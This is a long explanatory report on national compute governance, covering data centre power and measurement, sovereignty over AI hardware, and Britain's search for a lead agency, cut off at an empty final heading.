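# Compute governance as infrastructure policy: lead agencies, capacity targets and incentives tied to resilience

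## What compute is and how governments came to plan for it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the hardware and buildings that supply it. National AI plans mostly left it out until the early 2020s. Governments have since begun to plan for it as they plan for electricity or transport. They name a public body to lead, set a target for how much to build, and offer permits, grid connections or money to builders who accept conditions. This planning is one branch of compute governance, which also includes export controls on chips and reporting rules for the largest AI models.

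### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house and power large numbers of accelerators, chips designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is the main manufacturer. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators.

Data centers get electricity from the grid through a substation or from an on-site power plant, which often burns natural gas. Many companies use both. OpenAI planned to start with gas turbines at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and add a grid connection later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Backup generators, usually diesel, are there in case the main supply fails.

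Inside, the power goes to racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts the fans on this outdoor equipment in satellite pictures to estimate the size of sites whose owners publish little.

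By Epoch AI's figures, GPUs get about 41% of the electricity drawn by a site full of Nvidia equipment running at full load. For every watt the GPUs use, the whole server uses 1.53 watts, including its ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches and management machines between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws about 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs use.

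The factor of 1.4 is a form of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The ideal is 1.0. In late 2026 the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database could draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW) between them, and their computing equipment accounted for 15.7 GW:

PUE = 20.4 GW ÷ 15.7 GW = 1.30

Operators normally publish PUE as an annual average. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, while the average for sites of 30 megawatts (MW) or more is 1.44, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. PUE at peak load tends to be somewhat higher, because cooling uses the most power on hot days, and a grid connection has to carry that peak. PUE does not measure the quality of the computing, so a hall of obsolete chips can score as well as a hall of new ones.

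Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that. Land, buildings and utility works, which resemble traditional infrastructure, account for less than a third of the total.

### Training a model and running it

In training, a model learns patterns from a vast body of data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot answer at around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and they would reach a trillion answers if each received a thousand.

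Inference probably takes more compute than training and research across the whole economy, but the balance is different at frontier companies. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. Anthropic, by contrast, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, on Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Most research compute goes to experiments and abandoned models rather than the final training run. A country without a frontier developer may therefore need a different stock of machines from a country that has one.

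The hardware needs differ too. Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. When a model writes an answer, it produces one fragment at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each fragment, so the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, identify memory and the delay in links between chips as the main limits on this work.

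Distance usually adds little to the time a user waits for a model's reply. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long reply. For most uses, then, a country needs reasons other than speed to keep inference at home.

### Three ways to count it

Governments usually measure compute in units of power. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, gives a data centre's capacity as the maximum power it can draw and puts the UK's total at about 2 GW. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada's government also stated its November 2026 pledge in megawatts. Power is a sensible unit for planners because it is what a site demands from the grid, and outsiders can check it against permits and photographs.

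A data center's power capacity is a poor guide to its computing power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of computing equipment in late 2026, and Abilene had 824 MW. Yet Abilene had more computing power, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000. (An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022.) Abilene gets 57% more computing power from each megawatt because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

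A pledge of 500 MW could therefore refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site. The table applies the two sites' ratios to the pledge under each assumption, in that order.

| What "500 MW" covers | H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio | H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment only | 618,000 | 394,000 |
| The whole site, at a PUE of 1.30 | 476,000 | 303,000 |

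The highest figure is twice the lowest, and either would meet the pledge. Capacity is also a maximum, and Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60–80% of it. A national total such as the UK's 2 GW includes all data centres, even those that run payrolls and websites.

Counting accelerators measures compute more directly, and chip sales can be tracked. But chips differ in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's accelerators rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while the computing power they supplied doubled. Counts also depend on the definition of a chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so the same rack can be listed as 36 units in one document and 72 in another.

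Operations per second correct for this. The sum is simple: the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. The difficulty is that the peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats are faster and less exact. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows how much this can matter. For March 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States 850,000 H100-equivalents and China 110,000, a gap of nearly eight to one. In plain 16-bit operations per second the same machines are less than five to one apart. The H100-equivalent figure credits each chip with its fastest supported format, which favours whoever owns more chips with an 8-bit mode. (The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so neither ratio is a national total.)

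Peak speed also leaves out memory, a serious omission now that so much compute is used for inference. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold on one standard measure, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold. A chip with a high peak speed can therefore still generate answers slowly. Peak speed can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit operations per second had grown 2.6-fold.

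None of these units shows who uses a site's compute, which may be the largest gap for a government. Developers rent compute from cloud companies on terms that neither side discloses, so a site's customers can remain secret even when its power, chips and speed are all public.

### How two lines of thought met

Interest in compute as a matter for government came from two directions. One was researchers who worried about the risks of AI and wanted a way to oversee its development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, is the fullest statement of their argument. It argues that authorities can find, count and withhold chips far more easily than data or algorithms, and so can use chips to oversee what developers do. The paper credits Tim Hwang with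 an early version of the idea in 2018.

The United States had already tried a version of this in an October 2023 executive order, which told companies to notify the government of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Clusters have quickly outgrown its threshold, and Abilene alone is now capable of about twenty times that speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

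Economic concerns also led governments to plan for compute. Ministers had published dozens of national AI strategies, but few dealt with computing hardware. In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, economist Saurabh Mishra and Nvidia vice president Keith Strier examined 40 national plans. The plans averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2%, were about compute. Mishra and Strier wrote that no government leader could say how much compute their country had, how that compared with other nations, or whether it was enough.

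Strier also chaired a task force on the subject at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The outcome was the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which found that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. The blueprint proposed that each country write one, under three headings:

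- **Capacity:** how much compute exists and who uses it, now and in future.
- **Effectiveness:** whether the country has the skills, laws, research and affordable access to put the compute to use.
- **Resilience:** security, sovereignty and environmental sustainability.

Engineers generally use "resilience" to mean the ability to keep a service running through faults and attacks, or to restore it quickly. The OECD's unusually broad use of the term also covers ownership, supply chains and carbon emissions, and a plan could do well on one of these and badly on another.

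The blueprint also distinguished two aims. A country can "scale up", with a few very large systems for the most demanding models, or "scale out", with many smaller ones that give students, researchers and firms access. The OECD's examples of scaling out were Thailand and Indonesia, where universities house small clusters with government support. A national total in megawatts doesn't show which approach a country has taken, even though ten machines with the combined speed of one large machine cannot do the same work.

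The OECD made less progress on measurement. Its experts could not define one unit that would cover all AI compute, and they left open whether a country's domestic compute includes foreign companies' data centres on its soil or its own companies' data centres abroad. Only 27% of the 118 respondents to their survey regularly measured their own AI compute. People from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Anthropic, which needs them, chaired the expert group with a British official. Their involvement does not make the diagnosis wrong, but it made the group unlikely to conclude that countries needed less compute.

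The two lines overlapped from early on, partly because some of the same people worked on both. Lennart Heim, who was a lead author on the 2024 paper on oversight, had contributed to the OECD's blueprint. When Sastry and colleagues listed the compute governance that governments already practised, they put investment in domestic capacity and subsidised access ahead of export controls and reporting thresholds. The two are also linked in practice, because a government that helps to build a data centre can ask for something in return, such as better security or information about who uses the machines. But the aims can conflict, since a country short of compute may hesitate to put off the few companies able to supply it.

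Progress on the OECD's original complaint has been modest. The OECD's follow-up, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts the places where large cloud companies offer AI hardware to the public, but not the machines that firms and governments keep for themselves. In its guidance, the OECD still describes many national AI strategies as having nothing on domestic compute.

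The size of AI data centres has done more than any policy plan to make governments plan for compute. The record for computing power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty GW is about 5% of average American power generation and would be about 90% of the UK's. Projects on this scale compete with homes and factories for grid capacity, which brings in energy ministries, network operators and planning authorities that had little to do with AI before. The UK's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 is a response to that pressure. It offers developers of "strategic" data centres help towards a quicker grid connection if they meet tests on matters such as environmental standards and local skills.

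The OECD asked how much compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. A government that wants to get compute built also has to decide who leads, how much the country should build, and what to ask of companies in return for its support.

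## Whether compute is a strategic resource

Policy papers give several reasons for planning compute, often without distinguishing them. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) is typical, citing in its opening paragraphs sovereignty, economic resilience, the health service, defence and Britain's influence over how AI develops. Some of these reasons would justify security inspections, others subsidies and others state-owned computers. It helps to separate four claims: that compute is critical infrastructure, a regulated utility, a strategic resource or a sovereign asset.

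### Four claims and what each brings

Infrastructure is critical if its loss could seriously harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. This is roughly the official British definition, as set out by the law firm Slaughter and May. The UK government added data centres to its list of critical infrastructure on 12 September 2024, alongside 13 other sectors, including energy and water. The government's announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help in coordinating the emergency services. It covered cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as the buildings.

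The designation gave operators help but imposed almost no obligations on them. Slaughter and May expected audits, staff vetting and compulsory incident reports to follow. Eighteen months later, the government's factsheet *Data centres* (2026) acknowledged that the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. Binding duties need a statute. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose them, and the communications regulator Ofcom would enforce them. The House of Commons was still considering amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

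With a regulator and penalties, compute starts to look like a regulated utility. Singapore has gone further than Britain. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 and that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator can fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, and can act against operators that miss their economic promises. A water company usually has heavier obligations, since it must serve every household in its area at prices a regulator approves. The duties in the British bill concern security, continuity and reporting, so operators would remain free to choose their customers and prices.

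A government that calls compute a strategic resource fears having too little of it, whereas it can call its water mains critical without wanting more of them. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal for an EU law, states that computing infrastructures have become "strategic resources" critical to the Union's economic security. The phrase comes from the explanatory memorandum and creates no duty or power itself. It is used to justify the measures that would, including a mechanism to identify and support strategic data centre projects and a scheme to grade cloud services by sovereignty.

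Compute is a sovereign asset if a state can count on it and control it in a dispute. Calling it sovereign doesn't give the state that control, which requires ownership, a contract or legal authority over whoever runs the machines. Definitions of sovereignty also vary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the World Economic Forum's definition, which centres on reducing reliance on foreign technology, with IBM's, which centres on control and can apply to a company as well as a country. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, rather than as self-sufficiency. Vendors also use the term, and those that sell sovereignty have an interest in defining it as something a customer can buy. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Microsoft's "Cloud for Sovereignty" and an Nvidia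 guide to building sovereign models.

A data centre can be critical infrastructure for a country that neither owns nor runs it. Amazon's data centres in Britain, for example, have that status under the 2024 designation, and Ofcom may soon regulate them.

### The argument for home capacity

The Treasury's case for building at home has four premises, though the Covenant does not lay them out this way:

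1. Essential services are coming to depend on AI.
2. The supply of compute from abroad can stop or run short.
3. Capacity at home reduces that risk.
4. The market alone will not build enough of it.

Hospitals and many large businesses in the UK depend on data centres. In July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed in a heatwave, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. The government's factsheet puts the trust's unplanned technology costs at £1.4 million. It also reports that 62% of large UK businesses rely on data centre services.

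Dependence on AI in particular is newer, and there is less evidence for it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers use such models too. The argument is reasonable but rests on a forecast, since they describe the exposure as "prospective rather than immediate". Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and much defensive work does not need the best models.

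There is more evidence that foreign supply can stop, though the clearest case involved models rather than compute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* dates the order to 13 June and puts the notice at ninety minutes. International users regained the more widely used model on 1 July. The order outweighed the strong reason American AI companies normally have to keep serving foreign customers, who bring in a growing share of their revenue.

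Chips have come close to similar treatment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but the law that authorized it remains in force. Shortages can also occur without government restrictions, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that demand from AI developers has already caused them for GPUs and memory chips. A cut-off of cloud services would affect Europe quickly because, according to the European Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70% of its cloud market.

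The weakest premise, as it stands, is that home capacity reduces the risk. A British data centre full of GPUs would not have helped a firm that had built its work around Fable in June 2026. The order applied to the model's supplier, so customers who used the model through the big cloud platforms lost it when everyone else did. Home capacity would have helped a firm that had another model ready to run on it. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives some indication of how capable such a fallback is. When British and American government testers set it a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

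Imported chips are another difficulty. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. According to the index, national data centres mostly shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That shift still has some value. A remote service can stop within hours, while chips already installed in the country keep working after an embargo begins, so the country loses capacity gradually.

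A country under an embargo could not buy replacement hardware, so how quickly the embargo hurt it would depend on how fast its existing hardware aged. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt. A country that replaced them every five years would therefore spend $5.2 billion a year on each gigawatt to stay current.

Ageing matters less for running hospitals than for competing with frontier developers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Four years would bring six halvings:

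2⁶ = 64

If that trend held, a four-year-old cluster could train a model that would have required a cluster 64 times as powerful four years earlier. Although far behind the newest machines, the older cluster would be more useful than when it opened.

A state can also buy compute abroad. Spreading purchases across several countries reduces dependence on any single foreign government and guards against local failures, such as the heatwave that stopped both of the NHS trust's data centres. Brookings warns that domestic AI systems may be less resilient and less secure than international alternatives. In a general shortage, however, every host country has a reason to put its own users first. Domestic capacity may also be unavailable, because a developer in Britain may already have sold its computing time to customers elsewhere.

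These objections still leave a case for some domestic capacity, but perhaps not for very much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states starting with little acquire domestically controlled machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At Epoch AI's overall figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $300 million buys about 8 MW of computing equipment, or fewer than 80 standard Nvidia racks. The Treasury estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about 750 times as much. Britain's critical services would surely need more than 8 MW, and the cost estimate is only an order-of-magnitude figure. But even 80 MW would leave most of the 6 GW to be justified on other grounds, such as economic growth and international influence. The Treasury cites both, and they are respectable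 reasons, but they don't follow from the needs of hospitals and defence.

That leaves the market, where private money is plentiful. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. In Britain, the constraints are grid access and the cost of power. Clark and colleagues report that permission to connect to the grid can take years, and they cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States.

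Other countries have similar trouble. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. About 12% had reported a serious setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or a failure to find customers. The share was 25% in France and the Netherlands and 27% in Ireland. The usual causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Governments control several of these directly, so the evidence supports faster permits and connections more than subsidies.

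The stronger argument for intervention is that a market can build plenty of compute but too little that is resilient or under domestic control. When a data centre fails, its customers bear much of the cost. The government's factsheet estimates that outages cost customers £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019. An operator that does not bear these losses will tend to spend less on backup than its customers would want. It also has little reason to care which country could control the site in a crisis.

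### Why governments can control compute at all

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that let governments withhold it from other countries and regulate it in their own. It is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, often in one place. It is excludable because a supplier can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models. It is quantifiable, so officials can measure it and check what companies report. Its supply is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, manufacture and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits.

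For a country with no chip industry, the same list is also a list of vulnerabilities, because a foreign government can find and count the machines shipped to a data centre just as a domestic regulator can find and count the machines inside it.

All four properties have limits, and some are weakening. Compute is easy to count, but who has more can depend on the number format chosen. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after four years a developer could match a model at that threshold with 10²⁶ ÷ 64, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴, operations. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this problem. They also warned that some narrow models could be dangerous but need little compute, which makes them hard to detect by looking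 for large clusters. Outside researchers can miss even large clusters, as the gaps in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* show.

Governments can restrict access to chips more easily than they can restrict what people do with them. A buyer who cannot import accelerators may be able to rent them in another country, and no one can recall model weights after publication. American export law had not generally treated remote use of software services as an export. The June 2026 order departed from that, and legal commentators described it as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The order opened a way for governments to control AI that does not depend on chips.

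The claim that supply is concentrated has held up best. Sastry and colleagues warned that controls give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain. China is building one; CSET lists accelerators from Huawei and Baidu. Elsewhere, there was little sign of separate supply chains by late 2024. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the GPUs used American designs.

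### Location, ownership and operation

Whether a data centre counts as sovereign depends on which connection to the state matters, and international law recognises more than one. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). When a company from one country owns a data centre in another, both governments can therefore claim jurisdiction. As noted earlier, the OECD's experts could not agree on which country's total should include such data centres.

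If an American cloud company owns and runs a data centre in Britain, Britain can inspect it, tax it, set security rules for it and, in an extreme case, cut its power or occupy it. But the United States has jurisdiction over the company. Chatham House explains that the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel US-headquartered companies to provide data they store abroad. A US order to stop serving certain customers would put the company in a similar position to Anthropic's in June.

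Taking over the building would not solve Britain's problem. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A state that took over the site without the administrators, passwords and software updates would have legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty.

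If a British company owns and runs a cluster in a country with cheap electricity, Britain can give orders to the company. No third country's courts have an automatic claim on the company as the operator, so the cluster is well protected against prying. The site may also survive a heatwave or power failure that stops data centres in Britain. But the host government controls the land and the electricity. In a shortage, it could reserve the capacity for its own users, and Britain could do little except negotiate.

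For the United States, the data centre in Britain is itself a home-owned cluster abroad. Richardson and colleagues measured how common this arrangement is. American companies operated 18% of the non-US projects in their data, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment value, and for 56% of the value in projects with AI applications. Confirmed domestic operators had 11% and 19%. Richardson and colleagues then combined the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's compute is on American soil:

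0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

By this reckoning, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute, based on either the data centre's location or the operator's nationality. The figure is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for compute, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the operators behind 36% of the investment are unknown. If American companies run about 75% of that unknown part, as they do of the rest, the US share would rise to 88%. China's data centres are probably under-reported, however, and correcting for that would lower the share. Jurisdiction also doesn't guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host government resists.

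Location, ownership and operation each protect against different dangers.

| Danger | What would protect a state |
|---|---|
| A foreign court demands data from the operator | An operator outside that court's reach |
| A foreign government orders the operator to stop service | A domestic operator, or local staff who can run the site alone |
| The host country cuts the power or seizes the site | A location at home |
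| The owner sells the capacity to someone else | Domestic ownership, or a contract that reserves the capacity |
| A foreign government stops chip exports | None of the three; installed chips work until they wear out |
| A developer withdraws its model | None of the three; a stored open-weight model is a partial substitute |

A domestic site owned and run by a domestic company addresses the first four dangers, although it may be more expensive or less capable than a foreign one. The last two dangers remain wherever the site is and whoever owns or runs it.

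### Partial sovereignty

Research on national programmes in 2026 mostly finds that countries have sovereignty over some parts of AI but not others. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and illustrates it with five countries. Among them, India has its own language models and public computing facilities but relies on American clouds and GPUs. France backs the model developer Mistral, which is building data centres in partnership with Nvidia. Singapore trains models for Southeast Asian languages and uses both American and Chinese technology. Cruzes reaches a similar conclusion from engineering, arguing that a region has only partial AI sovereignty if its grid and cooling can support routine data analysis but not large-scale training, and that better software will not make up for this.

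Neither work tests what would happen in a dispute. CSET's case studies are short and draw on national documents and leaders' statements, which are better evidence of what countries want than of what they control. Cruzes offers a tutorial and a proposed design but no measurements of any country. Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, and optical networks are central to the argument, though the paper presents the views as personal.

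Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier models, and even those two rely on lithography machines or chip factories elsewhere. Among their examples, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has produced its own Falcon models, but it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Saudi Arabia plans 2,200 MW of capacity on similar terms. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 imported processors.

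If every country is only partly sovereign, describing a country that way does little to help tell a good plan from a bad one. The term fits both India and the United States, though a ban on American chip exports would hurt only India. A plan is easier to judge if it names the threats it is meant to guard against. A modest domestic cluster and a stored model could keep Britain's hospital systems running through a foreign cut-off, but no number of data centres would protect the country from a long chip embargo.

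## Which part of government leads

Governments need a public body to turn a list of threats into a plan, but few have an obvious candidate. Energy ministries deal with electricity, planning authorities with land, research funders with public supercomputers, and security agencies with cyber attacks. A lead agency is the public body responsible for a country's compute policy and for coordinating the other agencies. It can leave most of the work to them, but it must know whether they are doing it.

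### Six jobs

The table lists the work, the body that usually does it, and the British arrangement in late 2026.

| Job | Usual holder | In Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | A digital or science ministry, and the grid operator | Ministers and the National Energy System Operator (NESO), separately |
| Choose sites | Developers propose, planning authorities decide | Local councils, or a Secretary of State for projects that opt into the national regime |
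| Secure power | Energy ministry, energy regulator, network companies | The energy department, the regulator Ofgem, NESO and the network companies |
| Set security standards | A cyber security agency and a sector regulator | The National Cyber Security Centre advises; Ofcom would regulate under the pending bill |
| Allocate public compute | A research funder or the computing centres | The funder UK Research and Innovation, the centres, and two government units with reserved shares |
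| Check promises | Often nobody in particular | No single body |

The last job is easy to overlook. A planning authority can enforce a noise condition, and an energy regulator can enforce a network company's licence, but neither is suited to enforcing a promise to reserve computing time for hospitals or to buy British chips.

When two bodies forecast the same demand, their numbers can differ. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said Britain would need at least 6 GW for AI by 2030, a figure that HM Treasury's Covenant later repeated. NESO, which plans the electricity system, has lower numbers. *Completely lacking in teeth* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a NESO source whose scenarios give data centres of every kind about 4 to 6 GW of connected capacity by 2030, which puts DSIT's minimum for AI alone at the top of NESO's range for all data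 centres. Both could be right, since DSIT estimates what the country needs and NESO estimates what might be connected, but a network company has to choose one figure when deciding how large a substation to build.

### Britain's search for a coordinator

In 2021, the Government Office for Science called for a dedicated group to oversee large-scale computing. The UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), usually known as the Future of Compute Review, repeated the call. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the review's expert panel.

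The panel found that national laboratories, universities and research councils each bought their own machines. Each facility chose its own users, and no one checked whether the choices matched the government's priorities. Facilities did not routinely keep data on the applications they rejected, and commercial providers published no usage figures, so the panel could not say how much demand went unmet.

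As a remedy, the panel proposed a national coordinating body that would start work in 2024. It would carry out a ten-year vision and roadmap, help researchers find machines, and regularly survey supply and demand. It might also help public bodies buy secure and efficient equipment. The panel's example was Germany's Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a joint venture of the federal and state governments that combines the country's three main facilities, arranges access to them and trains their users.

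The panel's plan was for public research machines. It gave the body no role in finding sites or grid connections for private data centres, or in overseeing how people used the compute. Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues objected to the lack of oversight in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They asked for tiered access to public compute and a requirement that AI companies report training runs, with licensing as a possible later step. If ministers had accepted both sets of advice, they would have had to decide whether the same body should promote compute and regulate its use.

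They accepted neither in full. The roadmap that the panel wanted by spring 2024 appeared in July 2025, under a different government. In it DSIT still called the public system fragmented and warned that most of its machines would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It proposed several bodies instead of one coordinator:

- Edinburgh's supercomputing centre would take a leading role in a coordination consortium.
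- A forum of operators and users would help to shape purchases.
- A portal called AIRRPORT would give researchers a single way into the government's AI machines.
- The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, would each allocate a reserved share of those machines.

The portal directly addresses one of the panel's complaints, and researchers may not care how many committees are behind it. But DSIT made nobody responsible for the regular national survey of compute supply and demand, and a government can't tell whether its other measures are working without one.

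A coordinator could not have prevented the most visible delay of those years, because the dispute was over funding, which the Treasury controls under any arrangement. The Sunak government announced a large new supercomputer for Edinburgh in 2023. The Starmer government shelved it in August 2024, saying its predecessor had set aside no money, and revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

Private data centres meanwhile got their own coordinating bodies. One was the AI Energy Council, whose minutes for 13 April (AI Energy Council, 2026) list the ministers for AI and for energy as co-chairs, and also list senior people from Ofgem, NESO, National Grid and EDF. In November 2025 the UK Government promised a cross-government delivery unit for AI Growth Zones, areas it had picked for very large data centres. The Budget that month also gave DSIT the task of producing a strategic plan to clear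 speculative projects out of the queue for grid connections, according to PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025 DSIT to deliver datacentre plan* (2025).

Eight months later, in July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK Government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and telecoms to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office would drive overall strategy. A large data centre could now involve six departments: the three that took over DSIT's work, the energy department, the housing department (which handles planning in England) and the Treasury. The fact sheet does not mention data centres or compute, so it left open who would inherit DSIT's plan for them.

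The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, kept his brief and gained a place at cabinet meetings. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that he works jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. That gives compute a more senior advocate than before, though he no longer has a single department supporting him. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. She argues that DSIT could consider AI together with the infrastructure it runs on, and that three departments with wider briefs will find this much harder. She also notes that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, though her evidence comes from earlier ones and it was too soon to know what this one had cost.

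### The Ministerial Control Centre

Three months after the break-up, the government announced another coordinator. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a summary of the Covenant's text, describes a Ministerial Control Centre chaired by the Minister for AI. Ministers from the energy department and the Exchequer Secretary, a junior Treasury minister, would support him. The centre would help "strategic" data centres that pass the Covenant's tests to get power and planning permission sooner.

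The control centre is a group of ministers concerned with private sites and the grid. It has little in common with the body the 2023 panel proposed, which was a permanent staff of experts who would look after public machines and measure the country's compute. The control centre could succeed completely at its task without anyone learning how much compute British hospitals or universities lack.

For that task, though, ministers are probably the right people. Officials in a separate agency would have to ask the energy department to act on slow grid connections, while a minister from that department can commit the department to act during the meeting. The housing department's absence from the published list of members is therefore a gap, since faster planning is one of the centre's aims. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also run their own planning systems, and no committee in London can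 direct their decisions.

At the end of October the government had still not defined "strategic", so developers could not tell whether the centre would help them. Clark and colleagues described the Covenant in late November as voluntary. The centre therefore has a chair, supporting ministers and a list of support it can offer, but no public rule for deciding who receives it.

### Arrangements elsewhere

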